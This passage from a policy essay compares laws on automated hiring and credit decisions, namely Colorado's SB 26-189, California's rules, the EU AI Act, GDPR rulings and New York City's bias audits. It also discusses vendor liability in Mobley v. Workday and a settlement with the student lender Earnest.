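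Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit might delay the law. As of November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1, 2027 as the start date.

The statute's list of disclosures does not include the reasons for a decision, but the Colorado Department of Law (2026) added the principal reasons in draft rules in August. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers could not use a tool under the draft if its vendor could not supply those reasons. Seyfarth, another law firm, noted that decisions based on a risk score or an inference would need additional explanation, and that many vendors do not provide the necessary information.

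The attorney general's final rules, adopted on November 19, address the common defence that a human made the decision and the software only advised. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that if an employer looks at a candidate's score or ranking before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score or ranking influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence, such as what else the recruiter considered and whether she had the authority to disagree. The presumption is reasonable, because people who screened CVs in an experiment often followed biased AI advice.

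Another provision may exempt language models. Fisher Phillips points out that the law does not cover tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a human reviewer. Yet Nghiem and colleagues found that a candidate's name can change the evaluative language in such summaries. A recruiter who read only the summary could be influenced without knowing it, and the candidate might have no right to an explanation.

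The definition of human review requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also know the system's limitations and the main factors behind the output. Explanations alone often don't help people spot a model's mistakes, but other evidence could, such as records of a hospital stay that caused an applicant to miss payments.

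It is less clear how often people will get such a review, because firms can refuse one that is not commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the final rules specify when a firm may decline and also cover decisions about existing loans.

Businesses think the rules go too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this would not bind future enforcement. He also complained that the state had not estimated the costs. The complaint about timing is fair, since firms have about six weeks between the adoption of the rules and the start date.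 The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

California will begin to enforce its own rules on the same day. Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant who scores below 40, and a recruiter reads the other applications alongside their scores. California's rules cover the automatic rejections, but not the recruiter's decisions if she understands the scores, weighs other information and can overrule the scores. Colorado's law could cover both the rejections and her decisions. But California gives more protection to the people its rules cover, because a business must let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

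An exception covers some hiring and admissions tools, but only if they work for their purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to use it therefore has a reason to test for bias, even though the provision concerns appeals.

### What reasons can achieve without bias tests

The argument for Colorado's change is that the state's other laws already forbid discrimination. SB 26-189 does not weaken those laws, and a firm cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that it complied with SB 26-189 or that a computer was involved. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

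The old law also had practical problems. A firm required to prevent algorithmic discrimination would have had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness without knowing which one a court would prefer. Impact assessments can become a formality, whereas a notice at least reaches the person the decision affects. Amsterdam's welfare model passed every review before its pilot and still failed.

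Disclosing reasons can solve some problems by itself. An applicant who learns that missed payments counted against her can discover that they belong to a stranger and have the record corrected. The notice can also lead her to the vendor, whose name she might never have learned otherwise. A lender that has to disclose a reason may avoid inputs it would be embarrassed to defend.

But even a complete set of accurate refusal letters would not reveal a gap in approval rates between groups. A lender that approves 65 percent of 600 applicants from group A and 55 percent of 400 from group B sends 210 refusals to A and 180 to B. Someone who collected all 390 letters, and somehow knew each recipient's group, would find that 46 percent went to B. To tell whether this was disproportionate, she would also need to know that B made up 40 percent of applicants, and only the lender has that figure.

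The right to correct data has a similar limit, because it excludes opinions, predictions and scores. An applicant can use this right to have a wrong payment record fixed, but not to challenge a model that overestimates the risk of everyone in her group.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so an applicant who never receives an explanation cannot sue for one under this law. If a violation can be fixed, the firm generally gets 60 days to fix it before the state can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The 60-day provision expires in 2030. The applicant can still sue for discrimination under other laws, but she would need evidence of a pattern, which the firm may never have looked for.

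The argument that existing law is enough therefore depends on someone having a reason to collect the evidence. That argument was stronger when federal agencies examined lenders for disparate impact. Without reviving its 2024 act, Colorado could fill much of the gap by requiring deployers to record selection rates by group and give them to the attorney general on request. The state would not have to decide in advance how large a difference in rates is unlawful, although many lenders would have to infer applicants' race. Colorado already requires more of insurers, which must assess under a 2021 law whether their algorithms and outside data unfairly discriminate. SB 26-189 treats insurers subject to that law as meeting its own requirements in their insurance business.

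### The European Union's technical duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring explanation, bias work and robustness together. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and sets requirements for them:

- **Data.** Article 10 requires vendors to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.
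- **Transparency.** Article 13 requires instructions that let deployers interpret the output. These must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
- **Robustness.** Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Vendors must protect it against errors, corrupted training data and inputs designed to fool it.
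- **Explanation.** Article 86 entitles a person to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly harms her.

The permission to use sensitive data is an advantage over US practice, where lenders outside the mortgage market usually guess race from names and addresses. The Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap is acceptable. It also uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which leave much for technical standards and regulators to define. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for systems such as credit and hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

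Europeans already have a right to explanations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because, according to an automated assessment, she was a poor credit risk. On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the assessment had used and how, in a form she could understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but ruled that merely giving her a complex formula would not be.

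This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can omit the main reason for a low score. The court also requires firms to explain the procedure and principles actually applied, which gives an applicant grounds to ask for more.

The ruling is stricter than Colorado's law on trade secrets. A Colorado firm can withhold a trade secret if it tells the applicant it is doing so. In the EU, a company that relies on secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A regulator or court that can check the explanation against the model is much harder to mislead than an applicant reading a letter.

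This right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A separate 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA stops companies from avoiding this right by splitting up the process. If a lender relies heavily on a bureau's score, producing the score can itself count as the automated decision. Article 86 of the AI Act will extend explanations to decisions where people play a larger part.

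The rules on compensation are more uneven. People can claim compensation for damage caused by a GDPR breach, and EU discrimination law still covers indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone wrongly refused a loan cannot claim under them.

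### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated tools for bias every year. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios, which compare each group with the most selected group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability.

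The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply in full, although doing so would give rejected candidates useful evidence for a lawsuit under other laws. Employers also decide whether a tool "substantially" assists their decisions. An employer that expects a bad result can avoid publishing it by concluding that its recruiters make the real decisions.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The title refers to the other cases, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that the law does not apply to it.

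The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

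These findings show that a duty to test achieves little if the employer decides whether it applies and nobody checks, but they don't show that audits are useless. Colorado doesn't require audits, but it presumes that a score influenced any recruiter who saw it. In a law that did require audits, that presumption would remove employers' main excuse for not doing them.

### When the vendor has to answer

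An employer that buys a screening tool is responsible for its own hiring, but a fault the vendor built into the tool may affect decisions at thousands of employers. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US test case on whether applicants can sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him.

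Workday argued that it only supplies software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the plaintiff's disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers had handed over their traditional task of rejecting candidates, discrimination law had to cover whoever took it on, because otherwise employers could avoid the law by delegating to software. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose.

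In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim against Workday proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, a sign of how many people one vendor's tools may affect. The rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated, and the theory that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent may not reach a vendor whose tool only displays information.

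Under Colorado's new law, courts divide fault between the vendor and the deployer in discrimination cases brought under state law. If a court awarded $1 million and found the vendor 30 percent at fault, the vendor's share would be $300,000. A vendor is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to.

The law also cancels contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination, though either may buy insurance. This addresses what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. It may be the statute's most important provision for accountability, because a vendor that has to pay for discrimination has a reason to test for it even though the law no longer requires testing.

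A state can also require testing as part of a settlement. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model penalised applicants according to the average default rate at their college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A fixed rule also rejected people because of their immigration status, and some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models, keep an inventory of them and report to the attorney general on its compliance.
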